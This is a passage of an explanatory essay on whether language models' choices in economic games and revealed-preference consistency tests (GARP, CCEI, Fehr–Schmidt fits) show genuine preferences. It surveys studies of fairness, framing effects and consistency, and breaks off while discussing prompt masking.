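# Do choices in economic games show what a language model wants?

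## From a move in a game to a claim about wanting

Experimental economists study what people want by having volunteers play simple games with money at stake. They infer from the moves how much each person cares about fairness, risk or delay. A ranking of options inferred from what someone chose when other options were available is called a *revealed preference*. Since about 2023, researchers have run the same games with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some have concluded that a model is fair-minded, risk-averse or selfish.

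In a typical study, *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) told several freely downloadable models that a pot of money "must be divided between us" and asked what proportion they would offer the person typing. The two would split the pot accordingly if the person accepted, but the model would keep everything if the person refused, so a player who cared only about money would offer zero. OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, offered about half on average. Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models they tested are averse to inequality, and more strongly so than human players.

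That conclusion may be right, but inferring an aversion from a number typed in reply to a prompt takes several steps, and each step needs an assumption that the number alone does not justify.

### The three games

The case above is a version of the *dictator game*. In the standard form, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely self-interested dictator would keep everything, but *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites a survey of past experiments in which 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was about 28% of the sum.

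In the *ultimatum game*, the first player proposes a split, and if the second rejects it, both get nothing. A self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, and a self-interested proposer who expects this offers as little as possible. In the experiments that Cochard and Flage cite, proposers offer around 40% and responders reject about 16% of positive offers. The 40% is harder to interpret than the dictator's 28%, because a proposer may be generous or may fear a rejection. Researchers who want to measure generosity alone therefore tend to use the dictator game.

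In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each earns 3 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 dollars and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so self-interested players both defect and earn 1 dollar each instead of 3. Yet people often cooperate, even with anonymous strangers in a game they play only once. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with almost 2,000 participants in which cooperation rose as mutual cooperation became more profitable relative to mutual defection. Players who cared only about their own earnings would have defected regardless.

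Gächter and colleagues also caution that the payoffs in all three games are amounts of money, and that how money relates to what a player values is a separate matter. A dictator who gives away half has made a mistake only if their sole aim was to keep the money.

### How a model produces a choice

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every possible next *token*. A token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across a large body of human writing. In post-training, they turn this predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

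Developers often use human judgments to post-train language models, a method that Rawat (2026) describes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. People see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores. The reward model is a standard economic model of choice between two options, but the choices it is fitted to are the raters'. Rawat stresses that pooling comparisons from many raters does not yield a neutral "human preference", since the result depends on who did the rating and how the developers combined their judgments. If raters liked even-handed replies, training could push a model towards even splits in a game that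 no rater ever saw.

To run an experiment, researchers write a prompt. It often has two parts: a system prompt with standing instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and a user prompt that describes the game. The network computes its scores, called *logits*, and a formula called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and τ is the *temperature*, a setting that the experimenter can often control. The computer then draws one token at random with these probabilities. Suppose that only "A" and "B" have any significant chance and that the logit of "A" is higher by 1. The computer draws "A" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. The share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The same model can therefore give different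 answers to the same prompt, so researchers repeat each question many times.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this procedure is mathematically identical to a random utility model, which economists have used since the 1970s to analyse human choices. In that model, the chooser attaches a fixed value to each option, a random shock raises or lowers each value, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Economists have to estimate people's fixed values from their behaviour, but they can read a model's values directly from its logits if it is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can inspect its internal numbers. For closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, Buchanan and Foster estimate the values from repeated answers, much as economists do with people.

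The identity is exact, but it holds for every token a model produces, including the choice between a comma and a full stop, where few people would say the model wants anything. To read logits as values, Buchanan and Foster also assume that a logit equals the option's value multiplied by a constant, plus a term common to all the tokens in that context, and that the constant stays the same from one prompt to the next. They treat consistency as something to test, because the architecture doesn't guarantee it. Their experiments force the model to answer with a single token. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the final number depends on all the text before it, which could have been different if sampled again.

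No money changes hands when a language model plays a dictator game. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) opened one of its prompts with the words "Assume, you have", followed by an amount, and asked the model to divide it with a participant. Economists who study people normally avoid hypothetical stakes by paying out what the players earn. In some of the loss-sharing experiments that Cochard and Flage describe, players divided waiting time in the laboratory or a set of twenty electric shocks. A model receives only a description of payoffs and returns text, and it has no account for the money to go into.

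### The steps of the inference

The argument from the model's text to the model's wants has four steps:

1. Asked to divide 10 dollars, the model answered "5 each" in most runs.
2. The model tends to divide money evenly.
3. The model chooses as if it attached a cost to unequal outcomes.
4. The model wants outcomes to be equal.

Even the first line involves a judgment that the text counts as a choice. The model might have been writing what a fair person would do, or what an exam answer should contain. Einwiller and colleagues let their models reply in ordinary prose, then turned the text into data by having each model convert its own reply into a pair of numbers and discarding refusals and unusable replies. This procedure is reasonable, but it would make a model that often refused to play and otherwise split evenly look simply fair.

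Inferring a tendency from a model's choices assumes that the prompts tried are a fair sample of the prompts one could have tried. To address this, Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction and ran each ten times, at a temperature of 1, on eight models that have since been superseded. They also varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, which was sometimes litres of water or kilograms of rice. Most models centred on an even split throughout, and the DeepSeek and Claude models hardly departed from it. Google's Gemini was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". The long system prompt from DeepSeek's own product also made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT. Economists call the wording and layout of a choice, as distinct from its options and payoffs, its *framing*. A settled preference about money should not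 depend on whether a currency's name is abbreviated. The claim that a model "tends to divide evenly" is therefore well supported for some of these models and weakly supported for others.

The third line introduces a *utility function*, a rule that assigns each option a number so that the chooser can be described as picking the option with the highest one. For such a function to reproduce the choices, they must be consistent with one another, which is usually tested with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). The researcher must also pick the right kind of function. The usual one for fairness, from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, starts with the player's own money and subtracts one penalty for having less than the other player and another for having more. A dictator who holds the larger share faces only the penalty for having more, which is β for each dollar of difference.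 Passing one dollar costs the dictator that dollar but narrows the gap by two, for a net gain in utility of 2β − 1. The dictator therefore keeps passing money until the shares are equal if β is above one half, and passes nothing if β is below one half.

An even split therefore fits a β of 0.6 and a β of 0.9 equally well. It also fits rules that don't involve inequality, such as "name the number in the middle" or "give the answer least likely to offend". Researchers can rule out some of these possibilities, but only by using varied games. A function may also capture how a model ranks its options better than how strongly it prefers one to another. When Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments, the rankings mostly held, but moving an option to another place on the list, or adding a plainly worse third option, could change the strength of a preference.

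Going from "as if" to "wants" assumes that the function fits because the model has a state that works like a desire. Cook and colleagues reject this step, writing that "LLMs don't actually want anything", although they also speak of structured "latent preferences". Einwiller and colleagues list other possible sources of the even splits, including biases from training, a habit of treating fairness as the safe answer, and the absence of any self-interest. The last possibility deserves more attention. When a human dictator gives away 5 dollars, the gift is evidence of generosity because the dictator could have used the money. If money is worth nothing to the model, giving half of it away is no sacrifice, and the comparison with the human 28% is much less informative.

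### Three claims in one sentence

"The model prefers fairness" can be a summary of choices already made. It then means that the model divided money evenly in most runs, which a recount could confirm or refute. Such a summary can still mislead. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the Fehr–Schmidt function to the ultimatum-game play of Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google. As responder, Gemma accepted any positive offer, as a self-interested player would, but its fitted β, which measures aversion to getting more than the other player, was fairly high at about 0.54. The paper describes this combination as a stronger aversion to inequality than people show. It would be as fair to say that Gemma was averse to getting more than the other player but hardly averse to getting less.

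The same sentence can be a forecast that the model will also act fairly in games it has not yet played, or when it allocates a budget or negotiates for a client. Anyone who hands decisions to a model needs this forecast to be true because, as Buchanan and Foster note, no one can spell out in advance what the model should do in every situation. But a β of 0.54 implies an even split in the dictator game, and Gemma 3 offered nothing in Cook and colleagues' version of that game. The prompts differed, and the versions of Gemma may have differed too, so the mismatch refutes neither result, but it is a reason to check that a number from one game holds in another before using it there.

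The claim that a model wants fairness can also mean that something inside the network produces the even splits and would produce fair conduct elsewhere. A successful forecast does not establish this, because training could have instilled two separate habits that happen to agree. A failed forecast does not refute it either, because another influence might override a real inner tendency towards fairness when the wording changes. Direct evidence has to come from inside the model, ideally from altering the supposed cause and seeing whether both behaviours change.

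Researchers and philosophers disagree about which of these claims the games can support, and their positions fall roughly into five views:

- Consistent choices are preferences, in a model as much as in a person.
- A fitted utility function is a useful description of a model's behaviour, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to it.
- The choices belong to a character that the model plays, by default the helpful Assistant that post-training gives a chat model.
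- The choices repeat published findings, which the model met in its training text along with the games themselves.
- Wanting takes more than choosing, for instance beliefs about what a choice will bring about.

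## Choices that pass the tests of consistency

The view that consistent choices are preferences has a long history in economics. In 1938, Paul Samuelson showed that economists could analyse rational choice from observable data alone, without what *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) calls "unobservable constructs like utility". On this approach, if a single ranking of the options could account for everything a shopper bought, then the shopper prefers whatever ranks higher, and an economist does not need to know anything more, including what goes on in the shopper's head.

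Researchers already apply this standard to choosers whose inner lives they know little about. Harbaugh and colleagues tested seven-year-olds who chose between bags of crisps and boxes of juice, and they describe earlier experiments with rats and pigeons that pushed levers for food. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) cites studies of fruit flies choosing mates and ants choosing nest sites. None of these tests requires a theory of the chooser's mind, so anyone who demands one for a language model should explain why the model is different.

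Consistency also matters to people who delegate decisions to a model because, as Buchanan and Foster point out, a model whose choices run in a circle can be exploited. If it would swap A for B, B for C and C for A, a trading partner could charge a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle indefinitely. Economists call this a money pump, and it doesn't work on a consistent chooser.

### The axioms and Afriat's theorem

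The standard tests use choices from budgets. The chooser has some money, faces a price for each good, and picks a bundle, meaning a quantity of each good. If the chooser picks bundle x when bundle y costs no more, economists call x *directly revealed preferred* to y, because the chooser could have bought y instead. If y costs less than x, the preference is strict, because the chooser could have bought y and a little more of some good.

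Economists have proposed three versions of the requirement that such comparisons must not contradict one another:

- **The weak axiom** (Samuelson) covers pairs. If x is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle y, then y must not be directly revealed preferred to x.
- **The strong axiom** (Hendrik Houthakker, 1950) covers chains as well. If x is revealed preferred to y, and y to z, then z must not be directly revealed preferred to x.
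- **The generalized axiom**, or GARP (Hal Varian, 1982), keeps the chains but allows ties. If a chain leads from x to z, then x must not have been strictly cheaper than z when the chooser picked z.

Economists mostly test GARP because of a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967 and Varian later refined. According to Afriat's theorem, a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and increasing utility function could have produced all of them. Economists call such choices *rationalizable*. The theorem also supplies a way to check. One looks for a utility number u and a positive weight λ for each choice, such that for every pair of choices s and t:

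uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

The last part, pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ), is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t at the prices of choice t. The inequality therefore allows a rejected bundle to be better than the chosen one only if it was also more expensive. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that the "if and only if" means that once a model's choices pass, no further test of the same data could show that they fall short of this standard of rationality.

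Two choices are enough to violate GARP. At prices of 1 and 2 dollars, a chooser takes 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second. At prices of 2 and 1, the chooser takes 4 and 2. Each time, the chosen bundle costs 10 dollars and the other would have cost 8. Each bundle is therefore strictly preferred to the other, which GARP rules out. The choices also violate the inequalities, which require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive weights.

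Since one careless choice is enough to break GARP, economists also measure how serious the violations are. The usual measure is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1. Researchers calculate it by scaling down every budget by the same factor until the violations disappear. In the example, the 8-dollar bundle costs strictly less than the budget until the budgets shrink from 10 dollars to 8, so the CCEI is 0.8. This means the chooser wasted roughly a fifth of the money. A score of 1 means no violations, with one exception that Andrews describes. If a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one, the CCEI can be 1 even though GARP fails. Drawing the prices at random from a continuous range reduces the chance of such a tie to zero.

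### A fixed rule can pass perfectly

A program that spends half its budget on each good would buy 5 and 2.5 units under the first budget above, and 2.5 and 5 under the second. Each bundle would have cost $12.50 at the other prices, which is more than the budget, so the two choices don't conflict.

This program passes the consistency test at any prices. If it spends a of its m dollars on the first good, it gets a/p₁ units of that good and (m − a)/p₂ units of the second, so the product of the two quantities is a(m − a)/(p₁p₂). At any prices, this product is largest when a is half of m. Because the program spends half its money on each good, it always picks the affordable bundle with the largest product. That product is a valid utility function, so the program's CCEI is 1, even though it never compares two bundles.

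People can also use fixed rules. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried economics graduate students and faculty as the adult comparison group in their study of children. Most of them chose only crisps or only juice, and later explained that they knew this would satisfy GARP. They mainly wanted to avoid an embarrassing violation, so the preference behind their choices was mostly about the test. The researchers then switched to undergraduates who had not yet heard of revealed preference.

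A defender of the as-if view has a good reply to the half-and-half program. A person who always split a budget down the middle would have the same utility function, and an economist would use it to predict that person's purchases without asking how they arrived at the split. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) argues that consistent answers show a model behaves as if stable preferences guided it, just as economists treat consistent consumers as maximizing utility "regardless of whether the agent consciously optimizes". Seror accepts that the consistency may be mimicry of the training text, but argues that it could still shape the model's advice.

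More data of the same kind could not refute this reply, but the preference it describes covers only the kind of choices tested. If the experimenter replaced one of the goods with something worthless, the program would go on spending half its money on it, while a chooser who cared about the goods would stop. A test that never changes the goods cannot tell the two apart. Philosophers disagree about whether "preference" should cover both, but a forecast that treats them alike will sometimes be wrong.

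### How easily a random chooser passes

A common version of the dictator game is a consistency test that a model cannot fail. Suppose a researcher has a model divide pots of 10, 20 and 50 dollars between itself and someone else. The two goods are money for the model and money for the other player, and a dollar of either costs a dollar. As long as the model hands out the whole pot, every division of the 20 dollars costs 20, so none of them was available in the 10-dollar game. A choice from a larger pot can therefore be revealed preferred to a choice from a smaller one, but never the reverse, and a contradiction requires both. On a graph, the budget lines are parallel and never cross. A model could keep all of the 10 dollars, give away all of the 20 and decide who gets the 50 by coin toss, and still get a perfect consistency score of 1.

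Repeating the same pot can't reveal a violation of GARP either. Suppose the dictator keeps 7 dollars out of 10 in one run and 4 in the next. These choices violate the weak axiom, but not GARP, which treats the two divisions as tied because both cost exactly 10 dollars in each run. Einwiller and colleagues varied the size of the pot in their dictator games. This helps to show whether a model still splits the pot evenly when the stakes change, but it could not have exposed a violation of GARP, because a model that answered at random would also have passed.

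A real test has to vary the price of giving, so that a dollar the dictator gives up is sometimes worth more to the other player and sometimes less. The economists James Andreoni and John Miller did this with 142 college students and eight budgets, and according to Harbaugh and colleagues, only 9% of the students had any violations. In the earlier example, if the first good is money for the dictator and the second is money for the other player, the violation is that the dictator gives 4 dollars when giving is expensive and only 2 when it is cheap.

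In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed a way to measure how demanding a set of budgets is. A researcher simulates choosers who pick a random point on each budget line, and the share who violate GARP is the *power* of the test. The power is zero for parallel budgets. A random chooser facing the two crossing budgets in the example fails only if each pick falls inside the other budget. A third of each line lies inside the other budget, so the power is one in nine, and eight out of nine random choosers would look rational. Power rises quickly as the researcher adds budgets that cross.

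### GPT-3.5 and the 25 budgets

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported the first study of this kind on a language model. It tested GPT-3.5, which newer models replaced long ago, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest, but it still shows what a budget test can and cannot establish.

The system prompt told the model to act as "a human decision maker" and to choose the solutions "that you like most", so the choices may reflect the character in the prompt rather than the model's own preferences. It also required an answer in every round, to prevent replies that an AI cannot make decisions. In each of 25 tasks, the model divided 100 points between two goods whose prices varied at random. Chen and colleagues used four pairs of goods: two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and for a stranger, and meat and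 tomatoes. They ran the 25 tasks 100 times for each pair at a temperature of 0, for a total of 10,000 decisions. For comparison, 347 Americans, divided among three versions of the experiment, did the same tasks.

The test was demanding, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. Depending on the goods, GPT-3.5 had no violations in 81 to 95 of its 100 runs, while the share of people with none ranged from about 43% for food to 79% for money over time.

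Chen and colleagues then changed the presentation and left the exchange rates alone. In one variation, they reversed the wording of the prices, so that "every 1 point returns 0.8 dollars" became "every 1.25 points returns 1 dollar". In another, they replaced the free choice of numbers with a menu of eleven bundles from the same budget line. The average CCEI scores were:

| Goods | People, standard version | GPT-3.5, standard version | GPT-3.5, reversed prices | GPT-3.5, menu |
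|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or other | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the reversed wording, GPT-3.5's score of 0.698 was no better than a random chooser would get on similar budgets. In the standard version, GPT's score for dividing money with a stranger was on average 0.275 higher than that of random choosers, which puts random choice at about 0.72. With the reversed wording, GPT-3.5 even tended to buy relatively more of whichever good had become more expensive. The variations also lowered people's scores, but much less. The reversed prices lowered people's scores by about 0.03 on average and GPT's by about 0.15.

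Chen and colleagues asked the model comprehension questions before each version, and it correctly worked out, for example, that 90 points at 1.25 points per dollar come to 72 dollars, so it had not simply misunderstood the new wording. They suggest that "50-50 split" is such a common phrase in writing about allocation that the model fell back on it in an unfamiliar task. This habit can explain the model's choices in only some rounds, because dividing the points 50–50 every time is the half-and-half rule, which scores 1.

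The high scores in the standard version can also be explained by GPT-3.5 choosing in almost the same way whatever the goods were. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with two parameters to each set of choices. α is the weight on the first good, and ρ determines how readily the chooser switches to whatever is cheaper. For GPT-3.5, α was between 0.50 and 0.51 and ρ between 0.47 and 0.52 for all four pairs of goods. People's parameters varied more with the goods. They put a weight of 0.74 on their own money against a stranger's, but only 0.51 on money today against money next month, and their ρ ranged from 0.33 to 0.98.

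A chooser with both parameters at one half maximizes the sum of the square roots of the two quantities, which means dividing the points in proportion to the two returns. If a point buys 0.8 units of one good or 0.2 of the other, the chooser puts 80 points on the first and 20 on the second. GPT-3.5 gave exactly this answer to a trial question about sharing money with a stranger, and it came close in trial questions about money over time (75 and 25) and food (70 and 30). The rule "split the points in proportion to the numbers in the question" would therefore produce nearly the same fitted values in all four domains without any attitude to risk, delay, strangers or meat. The study doesn't establish that the model followed this rule. But it would be a strange coincidence if a chooser who cared about these goods traded them off at almost identical rates, and labeling the results "social preference"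 or "food preference" adds nothing to the prediction.

The hundred GPT runs should not count as a hundred subjects, because they behaved more like one chooser recorded a hundred times. In a further check, Chen and colleagues built synthetic choosers by mixing decisions from different runs. Only between 8% and 26% of these violated GARP, compared with more than 95% when they mixed the decisions of different people. People have different rankings, so mixing their choices produces contradictions.

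### Harder tests and newer models

Seror tested 39 models in October 2024 on moral questions instead of goods. Each model saw five statements, for instance that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, with a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In each of 160 rounds, it had to pick one of 100 combinations of answers. All the combinations in a round lay on the same "budget", so getting closer to the model's preferred answer on one statement meant moving further from its preferred answer on another. Seror compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same options.

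No model satisfied GARP exactly. Claude 3 Sonnet and a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher than at least 99% of the random choosers. Five more models passed at the 95% level, and another two at the 90% level. If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 95% level. Seven did, which is evidence that some were following a pattern. But the 30 models that passed at none of these levels could not be distinguished from random choice. Several picked "Option 1" every time, and one Mistral model added a note that its answer was "just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences". Size doesn't seem to have been decisive, since a Llama model with only one billion parameters passed at the 95% level while Mistral Large passed only at the 90% level.

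Seror warns against giving much weight to the low absolute scores, which were as low as 0.33 even among the seven models that passed. Each menu was a random sample of the possible combinations, so a model with firm views may not have found its favourite on the list. For the same reason, the test doesn't reliably show whether models became less consistent after GPT-3.5. The task was also much harder, and the models chose from a long list, a format GPT-3.5 had already done worse with.

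Song and colleagues tested transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They had ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between pairs of gambles, such as a 7-in-24 chance of winning 5.00 and an 8-in-24 chance of winning 4.75. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they stated the requirement in terms of probabilities. In one formulation, a model that picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must also pick A over C at least half the time. In the other, the model draws a complete ranking at random before each choice, which limits how the probabilities can combine. Only 11 of 600 statistical comparisons gave substantial evidence of a violation. All 11 came from versions with chat or instruction training, and six arose when the prompt stated the chances as percentages and the prizes with a dollar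 sign.

These results look much better than Seror's, but the design could hide a tendency to pick whichever gamble is listed first. Song and colleagues showed each pair of gambles in both orders and pooled the answers. A model that always took the first gamble would therefore seem to choose each one half the time, and probabilities of one half satisfy both formulations. This is a practical concern because Buchanan and Foster found an effect of list order.

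Andrews argues that researchers should make the tests much richer. Chen and colleagues used only two goods, and with two goods the strong axiom adds nothing to the weak one, because a contradiction among three bundles never appears without one between two. A model, unlike a human subject, can answer thousands of budget problems with many goods without getting tired. Andrews also suggests describing the same problem in several ways and counting any contradiction between the answers as a violation. By that standard, GPT-3.5's reversed prices would have counted against it. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito devised a further test for choices under uncertainty, which checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could together account for all the choices. Andrews knows of no study that has applied it to a language model.

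Other recent work that Andrews surveys has mixed results. A 2026 study by Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, but far fewer when models reasoned at length before answering. A 2025 study by Wen found that giving a model a role such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

Failing a hard test doesn't show that a chooser has no preferences. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, checked the choices of 154 human consumers across 50 budgets, and only 20 of the consumers satisfied GARP. Hardly anyone would conclude that the other 87% want nothing. If perfect consistency is too strict a requirement for people, a model's small violations don't prove that it lacks preferences. Nor does its perfect score on an easier test show that it has a better claim to preferences than people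 do.

### When developers train for consistency

Andrews also proposes using the axioms to train models. The developer generates budget problems, gives the model a role for each batch, collects its answers and computes the CCEI. Training then penalizes the model by 1 − CCEI, the distance from a perfect score. This requires no human raters, because the developer can detect a contradiction without knowing which answer is right. Andrews says this would not be enough for good behaviour, since a perfectly coherent model could be maximizing something terrible.

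Such training would also change what a pass is evidence for. If a model has never been trained on budget problems, passing a test that 99.9% of random choosers fail is good evidence that something stable governs its choices, even if that is only a simple rule. Once a developer has penalized violations, the penalty is enough to explain the pass, whatever the model's attitude to the goods. The model might not even learn a ranking that depends on what the goods are, because spending half its budget on each good would reduce the penalty to zero.

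Aguiar and Kashaev's training data is an extreme example. To create a synthetic consumer, their program draws random spending shares for each new budget and redraws until the latest choice is consistent with all the earlier ones. Every resulting consumer satisfies GARP, so by Afriat's theorem a utility function exists that rationalizes all of that consumer's purchases, even though the program did not use a preference ranking to generate them. Andrews reports that a forecasting model trained on this data still became substantially better at predicting what real consumers choose.

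A defender of the as-if view can answer that it doesn't matter where a preference comes from. People learn many of their preferences from parents and advertisers, and we still count those preferences as theirs. Buchanan and Foster's last experiment supports this answer up to a point. They fine-tuned an open-weight model, meaning they trained it further on a narrow task, so that it would choose investments with a risk aversion they had fixed in advance. Its choices then matched the target closely. This result shows more than consistency, because the training gave the model a definite trade-off between risk and return, and it seems fair to say that the model now has that attitude towards portfolios of this kind.

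But Buchanan and Foster knew the ranking because they had trained it into the model, and the test confirmed that the training had worked. Someone who tests a commercial model usually doesn't know what its developer trained it on. That person would learn the most from budgets that the training is unlikely to have covered, with three or more goods, prices worded both ways, and occasionally a good that nobody should want.

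## Fitting a utility function to a model's offers

An economist can fit a utility function to a language model's choices without claiming that the model has preferences. The function then summarizes hundreds of answers in two or three numbers, and it is useful if it predicts answers that nobody has collected yet. Cook and colleagues take this view. They deny that models want anything, but they fit the functions because people are beginning to use models in financial advice, trading and policy analysis, and a user who misjudges what a model tends to favour may get poor advice from it.

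This view makes no claim about desire, so arguments about the nature of desire don't count against it. It can still fail if the choices are not enough to determine the numbers, or if the numbers change when someone rewords the question.

### Three ways to ask for an offer

Cook and colleagues tested ten open-weight models from five developers. Most had between 7 and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and two Llama 4 models from Meta were much larger. The main task was the dictator game, in three wordings. In the first-person wording, the model reads about a pot to divide "between us". In the third-person wording, it reads about a game between Player A and Player B and is then told that it is Player A. In the adviser wording, it reads about the same game and is asked to help Player A decide. Each model gave 120 answers across the three wordings and pots of different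 sizes, with and without a request for reasons.

The table shows the average share offered when the prompt did not ask for reasons. The last column is the fitted aversion to keeping more than the other player, which the next subsection explains.

| Model | As adviser | First person | Third person | Fitted aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | none |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
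| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 2.59 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 1.53 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 2.32 |
| Phi 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1.48 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 3.68 |

Gemma 3 offered nothing in any of the three wordings and, when asked why, cited "rational self-interest". OLMo 2 offered about half in all three. Mistral Small 3.1 offered almost nothing as adviser and almost half as Player A, although the payoffs were identical.

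Mistral Small made generous offers on its own account but advised Player A to give nothing. This doesn't show that it is selfish on behalf of others, because only the adviser wording tells the model that Player A's objective is to get the highest possible number of points. Zero is the correct advice for that objective, and Mistral Small may simply have followed the instruction. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 had the same instruction and still recommended giving away half the pot. That is bad advice for a user who wanted the points, whether it came from a strong lean towards equality or from a failure to understand the game.

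Cook and colleagues also ran a check called the pie game, in which Player A divides the pot into two accounts and Player B picks one. A selfish divider and a fair divider would both make the accounts equal, and all the models came close. This suggests that they could handle the format, but a model that answers "half" to any question about sharing would also pass.

### What the fitted number measures

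The function that Cook and colleagues fitted is a version of the Fehr–Schmidt function. If the dictator offers a share p of the pot, the value of the offer is

v(p) = (1 − p) − a·max(1 − 2p, 0) − b·max(2p − 1, 0)

Here a is the penalty for keeping more than the other player gets, usually called β, and b is the penalty for keeping less.

For offers below one half, this simplifies to (1 − a) + (2a − 1)p, a straight line from 1 − a for keeping everything to 0.5 for an even split. Offers above one half are always worse than an even split. The best offer therefore jumps from zero to one half as a rises past 0.5, and no value of a makes 0.3 the single best offer.

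Cook and colleagues report their estimates as logarithms, so the figures need converting. For people, they cite a meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi with a log of −0.86, which makes a about 0.42. Keeping everything is then worth 0.58, more than the 0.5 from an even split, so a person with this value gives nothing. For Mistral Small 3.1 the log is 0.423 and a is about 1.53. Keeping everything is worth −0.53, and the model should split evenly. (Since Cook and colleagues reverse the usual labels, the human 0.42 may belong to the other penalty. Their second human figure, about 0.49, is also below one half, so the forecast would be the same.)

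But most human dictators do give something, and the average gift is about 28%. The average value of a doesn't show this. If half of a group had an a of 0.70 and the other half an a of 0.14, the average would be 0.42, but half the group would split evenly, and the average gift would be 25%. The human number summarizes different people, while the number for Mistral Small summarizes repeated answers from one network, so the two are harder to compare than they look.

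Estimating a is harder when it is above 0.5, because without randomness every such value predicts the same even split. To get a definite number, Cook and colleagues assume that the model chooses noisily among eleven offers (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), with probabilities proportional to exp(v(p)/λ), where λ is the amount of noise. An even split is worth 0.1 × (2a − 1) more than an offer of 0.4, so the odds between them are exp(0.1(2a − 1)/λ). For Mistral Small 3.1, with a λ of about 0.29, an even split should be about twice as common as an offer of 0.4. The more tightly the offers cluster just below one half, the larger the estimate of a.

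However, this scatter reveals only a ratio. Offers below one half depend on (2a − 1)/λ and offers above it on (1 + 2b)/λ, which gives two quantities for three unknowns. The published values for Mistral Small 3.1 (a = 1.53, b = 2.09, λ = 0.29) predict the same offers as a = 0.85, b = 0.38 and λ = 0.10. The paper reports a small standard error for this model's a, but more answers to the same question could not show which set of values is right.

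The offers show that a is above one half for this model with the wording that produced them. How far above depends on how much noise one assumes, and so does any claim that the model's aversion is several times stronger than a person's. The usual remedy is to vary the price of giving. If each dollar given up became two dollars for the other player, giving up one dollar would close the gap by three, and the value would rise with slope 3a − 1 instead of 2a − 1. As long as the noise stayed the same, comparing the two slopes would give a without knowing λ. Cook and colleagues found stable offers, but they varied only the size of the pot. Budgets that differ only in size never cross, so their test could not have exposed a contradiction.

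The published values also describe the third-person wording better than the others. They imply that Mistral Small 3.1 offers 0.43 on average and nothing in about 1% of runs. Its observed average is 0.44 in the third person, but 0.16 in the first person and near zero when it gives advice. Gemma 3 has no estimate because it always answers zero, which leaves no variation to fit. Cook and colleagues say that the Fehr–Schmidt function is flexible enough to rationalize "essentially any observed behavior" in this game, so a good fit is weak support for the function. A stronger test is whether it predicts offers in a situation that wasn't used in the fitting.

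### New stories, new characters and a push from inside

Cook and colleagues then tried to change the models' offers in three ways. One, which they call prompt masking, keeps the payoffs but changes the story around them. In one mask, a currency trader can offer a buyer a position worth $100,000 at a discount of p. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. As in the dictator game, the trader earns most by choosing p = 0. Both Llama 4 models chose p = 0, including Scout, which had offered almost half in the unmasked dictator game.

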